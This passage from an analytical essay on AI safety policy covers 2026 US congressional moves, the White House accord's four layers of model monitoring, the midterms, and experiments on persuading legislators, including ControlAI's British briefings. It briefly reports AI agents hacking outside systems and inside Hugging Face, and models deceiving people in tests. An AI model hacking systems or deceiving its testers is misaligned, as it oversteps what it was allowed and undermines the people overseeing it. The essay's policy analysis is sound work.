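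On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the bill that he and Schatz had written, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill would have required developers to let the new board see models early and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting. He thought the bill gave the board too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said that any federal standard also had to deal with state laws.

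This is weak evidence, because senators often make such requests knowing they will fail, to put an opponent on record. The bill also did not have a number yet, and few senators of either party could have studied it.

Cruz's remark about state laws suggests a possible deal. He wanted a federal standard to preempt them, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed preemption if that standard was too weak. In principle, a federal standard could be strong enough for Cantwell and still replace the state laws that bothered Cruz. But Cantwell was not in the talks, and a president who thought the danger was a hoax had no reason to sign a strong standard. Either obstacle could have prevented a compromise.

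Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, was somewhat more hopeful, because the two parties most often work together in crises. He lists three big laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, from the Congress that followed the Covid outbreak and the attack on the Capitol. The first two mostly spent money, which is easier to agree on than restrictions. The gun law is a closer match for AI legislation. Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. But the president wanted to sign it, and everybody could see what had happened in Uvalde, whereas few voters could say what an AI agent did inside Hugging Face.

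The lack of a new law after four days also doesn't show that the opening has closed. Congress took nearly seventeen months to finish a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though it already had drafts. On that timetable, a law prompted by the events of September 2026 would arrive in early 2028.

### The White House accord

The president acted first again. On 29 September, while Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump had the heads of the AI companies to lunch at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

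1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

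This design is reasonable and roughly matches how banks organise their risk management. None of the four layers gives the government a role, and the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump described the accord as morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, OpenAI already had people who recognized the danger, but nobody who could make the executives listen. The board committee is the only part of the accord that might help with that.

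The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
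| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The auditors will therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. This may be reasonable, since an auditor can help a company write better standards. But Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and that the last commitment is only an aim. A company could meet every deadline by February without anyone outside it learning whether its models are safe.

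### Did the accord close the opening?

There is a fair case that the companies' signed document reduced the pressure to legislate. Johnson left the White House that day with no promise of legislation and praised the industry's own principles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled because the companies were "accepting responsibility". A legislator who does not want to vote on AI can now answer worried constituents by pointing to a signed document, auditors and dates. The voluntary promises of 2023 were useful in the same way.

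The timing counts against this, because two weeks before the accord, Johnson had already ruled out a moratorium and signalled that the House would not act before the recess, and Barrasso saw no vote coming. The accord can hardly have stopped a bill that was not moving, so its effect in September was probably small. It could even make a law easier to pass later. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations, so a sponsor could copy the four layers into a bill, add a penalty, and challenge the companies to oppose what they have already signed. Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start".

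Democrats did not treat the signing as the end either, and a week later they were pressing the White House about an AI framework that it still had not published (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Schatz had said that Congress should take up AI in the session between the election and January. But in early December the bills were still pending, and members were talking about the next Congress.

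We will learn more from the companies' behaviour in early 2027 than from anything so far. If one of them misses a deadline, or an auditor resigns in protest, supporters of a law will be able to point to a new event and a broken promise. If all six comply on time, opponents will have a better argument than they had in September. But compliance would be weaker evidence than a failure, because the companies wrote the standards themselves and will find them easy to meet.

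### The midterms and the next Congress

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers. AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the result was not a vote for AI safety. But it removed two of the obstacles, because Johnson and Thune will no longer decide what reaches the floor. Jeffries had promised in September that AI would be a priority for his party, and several House Democrats had talked about dealing with it in 2027.

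Most bills in the Senate will still need 60 votes, and Trump can still veto them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that only light regulation can therefore become law. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer light regulation under any president, but the point about votes and the veto is correct. A strict law would need many Republican votes, or a place in a spending or defence bill that Trump did not want to veto.

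But a majority lets Democratic chairs hold hearings, demand documents from companies and make them explain their incidents under oath, all without needing the president. In Kingdon's terms, the election moved AI safety much more firmly onto the governmental agenda but only a little closer to the decision agenda.

Interest shows little sign of fading, although Downs would have expected it to by now. In early December Sanders declared AI a national emergency. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, were joining Moran to launch a House caucus on AI safety, the first to concentrate on the risks of advanced systems. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint House and Senate committee.

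Three months is a short time, though, and these were mostly members who already cared. Nobody has yet counted that autumn's speeches and hearings, so we cannot tell whether the other five hundred or so members were still paying attention. New incidents, an election and a White House ceremony also kept AI in the news, and the next few months may be quieter. Judging by the number of witnesses at AI hearings, interest declined only modestly after 2023 and then revived.

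The stage of Downs's cycle to watch for, when people discover what a solution would cost, may have begun. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith links the fall to the new make-up of Congress. Share prices fall for many reasons, and Congress had not passed anything. But millions of Americans hold these shares through their pensions, just as millions once owned the cars that caused smog, and members who support strict limits on AI will eventually hear from them.

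If Downs was right that new organisations outlive the public's interest, the task force, the caucus and the proposed committees are worth taking seriously, even though none of them is a safety law. The new organisations do not all have the same aims, and anyone with a proposal can use an opening that safety campaigners helped to create. In the week after Coxon's warning, two House members were also founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which wants a say in any federal rules.

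Slotkin's model for a joint committee was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. It put nuclear energy under a single committee with expert staff, members from both chambers and the power to send bills to the floor. AI safety has no such committee. Although the joint committee was supposed to oversee nuclear power, it became the technology's leading advocate in Washington. It met largely in secret and gave critics of reactor safety little hearing for two decades. Baumgartner and Jones treat nuclear power in those years as a classic policy monopoly. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after the public had turned against nuclear power.

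## Attempts to win lawmakers' attention and what they achieved

Campaigners can also approach legislators directly, without waiting for an alarming event or an election. They send emails, ask for meetings and pay for advisers. Most can only guess what this achieves, but a few researchers have run field experiments, in which they approach legislators in randomly chosen ways and compare what the legislators do afterwards.

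### An email to every state legislator

The best evidence on AI comes from the email experiment that preceded Jacobson and colleagues' survey. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office got one of six emails, which paired one of three approaches with one of two frames.

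All six emails invited the office to an online seminar for state legislators that December. Some also told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave facts about AI and linked to fact sheets. The control group's emails added only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Three of the six emails stressed AI's ethical side, and three stressed economic and technological competition. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it.

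Emails that told a story raised legislators' engagement by 34 per cent over the control group, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition among legislators of both parties, whereas Schiff's earlier study of tweets had found a significant effect only for innovation.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so they mean little without that group's engagement rate, which Schiff and Schiff leave out of their summaries of the experiment. The table shows what the increases would amount to at three invented rates if each approach were used with about 2,400 offices.

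| Control offices that engaged | Control | Expert information | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 5% | 120 | 154 | 161 |
| 15% | 360 | 461 | 482 |

Another email experiment gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. Researchers at Cornell sent more than 32,000 messages in the style of constituents' letters to about 7,000 state legislators. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the messages written by people and 15.4 per cent of those written by the language model GPT-3. Although clicking takes less effort than replying, legislators have more reason to answer a constituent than a think tank, so the bottom row is probably too high. In the top row, telling a story gained the think tank eight more offices nationwide.

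Legislatures with long sessions and large staffs engaged more with the emails, as did those in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see the first result as a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need outside information are the least likely to open it. The second result may matter less now that states pass so many AI laws, because few legislators are still new to the subject and many more groups write to them about it. None of the emails focused on catastrophic risk.

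### Briefings on real bills

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether information from lobbyists could persuade legislators to cosponsor bills, a public commitment that clicking on a link does not involve. The first experiment, in a southern state in 2016, covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who regularly campaigned at the legislature briefed some of the members in person, and a staff member from the legislature's veterans' caucus briefed others. Both gave the same information, on four bills that the researchers had picked at random for each member.

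| Who gave the briefing | Share of bills cosponsored | Effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | – |
| Campaigner | 13.5% | −1.2 points |
| Caucus staff member | 26.7% | +4.0 points |

The adjustment matters because two bills that were already popular happened to come up unusually often in the staff member's briefings. It reduces the staff member's apparent effect from more than 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the remaining effect could easily be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information works when it comes from legislative staff but not when it comes from a lobbyist. Their figures support the claim about the lobbyist better than the claim about staff.

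The first half depends more on an experiment that Zelizer ran in the same legislature a year earlier. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators while working for a caucus, again on four bills chosen at random from 16. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, or 60 per cent. That is a large effect on a public act, but the evidence comes from one state and one uncontroversial cause.

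Camp and colleagues' other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. Lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators about education spending and asked them to tweet their support. Legislators who got the lobbyists' research tweeted no more often than those who did not, and a second round of lobbying the next year made no difference. Very few tweeted at all, and in the last experiment nobody did, so these results cannot rule out a small effect, though they do count against a large one. Camp and colleagues also mention an experiment in which lobbying legislators' aides raised public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner.

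Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, found that information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. Briefings also had more effect when a legislator's close colleague favoured the bill. This suggests that briefings mostly help sympathetic members make up their minds, and that winning over one member can make it easier to win over the next.

All these bills already existed, and several were close to a vote. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when people are still deciding what to draft or which bill a committee should take up. Most AI safety proposals are at that earlier stage, so AI safety campaigners may still have influence even though these lobbyists failed. But the lobbyists' failure shows that good information, and even a good relationship with the members, is not always enough.

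### ControlAI's meetings in Britain

ControlAI, whose supporters watched the December 2025 Westminster Hall debate from the gallery, relies mainly on personal briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by one of its policy advisers, describes how the briefings began. Between late 2024 and May 2025, the adviser briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it emailed members and kept writing until they answered.

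A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez usually began with the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, because members took the claim more seriously from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies than from a campaigner. García Martínez then explained how developers train AI systems and why they do not fully understand them, gave examples of models that had deceived people in tests, and finally asked the member to support a public statement.

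About 80 to 85 per cent of the members were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems. Several members and aides said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks. They were being polite to a guest, but the remark fits the official record of ministers' meetings. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

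One in three of the members whom García Martínez met agreed to support the statement. Aides and MPs who saw it early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 members had signed after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 7 per cent of MPs had signed. About three full-time staff did the work.

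The statement is a little easier to sign than its reputation suggests. It reports that scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a member can sign without personally estimating that risk. It does say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks only that the government introduce the binding regulation of powerful models it had already promised. A Labour MP could support that without attacking Labour policy.

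There was no control group, and the members who agreed to spend 45 minutes on AI risk were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails. Some might have signed without a meeting. The analysis by lgonza gives a success rate of 48.5 per cent for meetings with members who were not yet supporters. Applied to 160 meetings, that gives about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 people seem to have signed by email or before their meeting began.

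The rise from one in three to almost one in two has several possible explanations. García Martínez had more practice by then, and a longer list of colleagues' names makes signing feel safer. García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that support began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 members had joined, as supporters introduced their colleagues. This agrees with Zelizer's finding about colleagues' influence. But the account also acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development were making members more interested, and both would have done so without ControlAI.

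A small group with no connections can probably get dozens of legislators to sign a strongly worded warning. Most of these members had barely thought about the subject before, so it is unlikely that all of them would have signed such a statement anyway. It is not known how many of the 125 signatures the briefings caused. ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings fairly easily by listing the members it has not yet met, contacting a random half of them this year and the rest next year, and comparing what the two halves say in Parliament before the second half is contacted.

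Comparisons with other campaigns are less informative. lgonza compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns on issues such as climate change and the European Union, and judged it one of the fastest and cheapest. The analysis declares a conflict of interest, since its two authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. They also chose which campaigns to compare, and a signature meant something different in each.

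ControlAI also gives its supporters a tool for writing to their own representatives. British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, which ControlAI thinks produced five to ten signatures, at best one per thousand emails. A meeting was hundreds of times more likely to produce a signature than an email, but took far more staff time. Campaigners often show lawmakers polls as well. García Martínez showed members a survey in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and members generally responded well. American evidence is less encouraging. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators were not interested in learning what the public thought.

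Other groups, such as the nonprofit CivAI, show legislators the danger through live demonstrations of what AI can do. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists a working group of legislators from several states among CivAI's audiences. Demonstrations might get the attention of members who know AI only as a mediocre source of recipes, as one British aide described ChatGPT to García Martínez. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

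### An evening at Harvard

One attempt to measure persuasion about extinction directly was an event in a Harvard lecture hall in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked its own questions.

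Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The median estimate among these 89 of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

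That jump in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, kept their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Knew about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
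|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the risk in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how sceptics would respond. Half the audience is also missing from the results, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. If none of the missing people changed their minds, the average rise for the whole audience was about 3 points.

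Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and the speaker helped to write the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The most useful result is probably the difference between newcomers and experts, since both groups heard the same talk and began with similar estimates. Most legislators are newcomers, which helps a campaigner who reaches them first, but the next visitor, perhaps from an AI company, may persuade them just as easily.

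### Advisers whom donors pay for

Donors can also fund congressional fellowships, in which a nonprofit pays a specialist to work for a member or committee, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress this way since the 1970s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, places people who know about AI and other new technologies.

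In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics thought the donor was buying influence. Fellows help to decide whom a member of Congress meets, draft questions for hearings and summarise bills, whereas a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. The critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from biased software and towards speculative catastrophes, and that remedies such as licences for advanced models would protect the leading developers, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

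Defenders of the programmes answer that Congress lacks technical staff and will not pay for enough of them. The fellows take instructions from the member, not the donor, and the office can ignore their advice. Members ask for fellows because nobody else in the office can explain how developers test a model. Politico later reported that Google and Microsoft had also helped fund AI fellows in the Senate, through the scientists' association.

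Zelizer's experiments strengthen both sides' arguments. If legislators trust information more when it comes from staff than when it comes from a lobbyist, a fellow can do a great deal to inform an office, but a donor who chooses the fellows also gains influence that a lobbying budget cannot buy. A foundation that pays only for experts on catastrophic risk influences which subjects the office will understand well, even if it gives no instructions and every fellow is neutral.

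Members could reduce the problem by publishing who pays each fellow and by taking fellows from programmes with different donors. Congress could remove it by paying for the experts itself, as it did when it had the Office of Technology Assessment. It is unclear whether fellows have changed any legislation. Offices that want an AI specialist are already interested in AI, so they might have written the same bills without a fellow. A programme with more requests than fellows could test this by assigning fellows by lottery and comparing the offices that received one with those that did not.

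### From a click to a law

Each kind of outreach targets a different step toward legislation, and the evidence of its effects is weaker for more important outcomes.

| Step | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 28–34% more engagement than in the control group | Randomised, on AI |
| Meeting | More than 160 in Britain in about sixteen months | Campaigner's count |
| Public support | 125 signatures on ControlAI's statement | Campaigner's count |
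| Public support for a bill | No gain from lobbyists, about 5 points from staff briefings in one experiment | Randomised, not on AI |
| Proposal in Parliament | An amendment and a bill | Public record, cause uncertain |
| Law | None yet | – |

No study follows the same legislators through every row, so multiplying the percentages together would be a mistake. The rows cover different people, including those who click on a think tank's link in Ohio, those who cosponsor veterans' bills in another state, and those who sign a statement in London.

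Britain comes closest to showing the whole sequence from lawmakers' attention to legislation. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice, once on the idea of an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft and 11 MPs from three parties cosponsored, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By early May the Commons had not considered it.

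The amendment is better evidence of influence than a signature, since ControlAI's staff worked on its text. So are a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which two of the group's own people testified. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with bringing them about. Hearings put a subject on the agenda, at least briefly. But the amendment's 11 cosponsors amount to less than a tenth of the signatories. Only MPs could sponsor it, but most of the MPs who had signed did not.

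By July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading a push in the House of Lords through ControlAI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Sobel then went further with a bill to ban superintelligence. On 8 September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in both Britain and the United States were seeking such a ban. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

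The British government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so a backbencher's bill rarely passes if ministers oppose it. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers. lgonza counted about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI in a period when the AI industry had hundreds.

One of the eight campaigns in lgonza's comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, led to a law. It launched in May 2005 to demand binding national targets for cutting carbon emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill after eighteen months, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008 with support from all the main parties. By then most politicians already accepted that climate change was a serious problem, whereas ControlAI could not assume they saw superintelligence that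 way when it sent its first emails.
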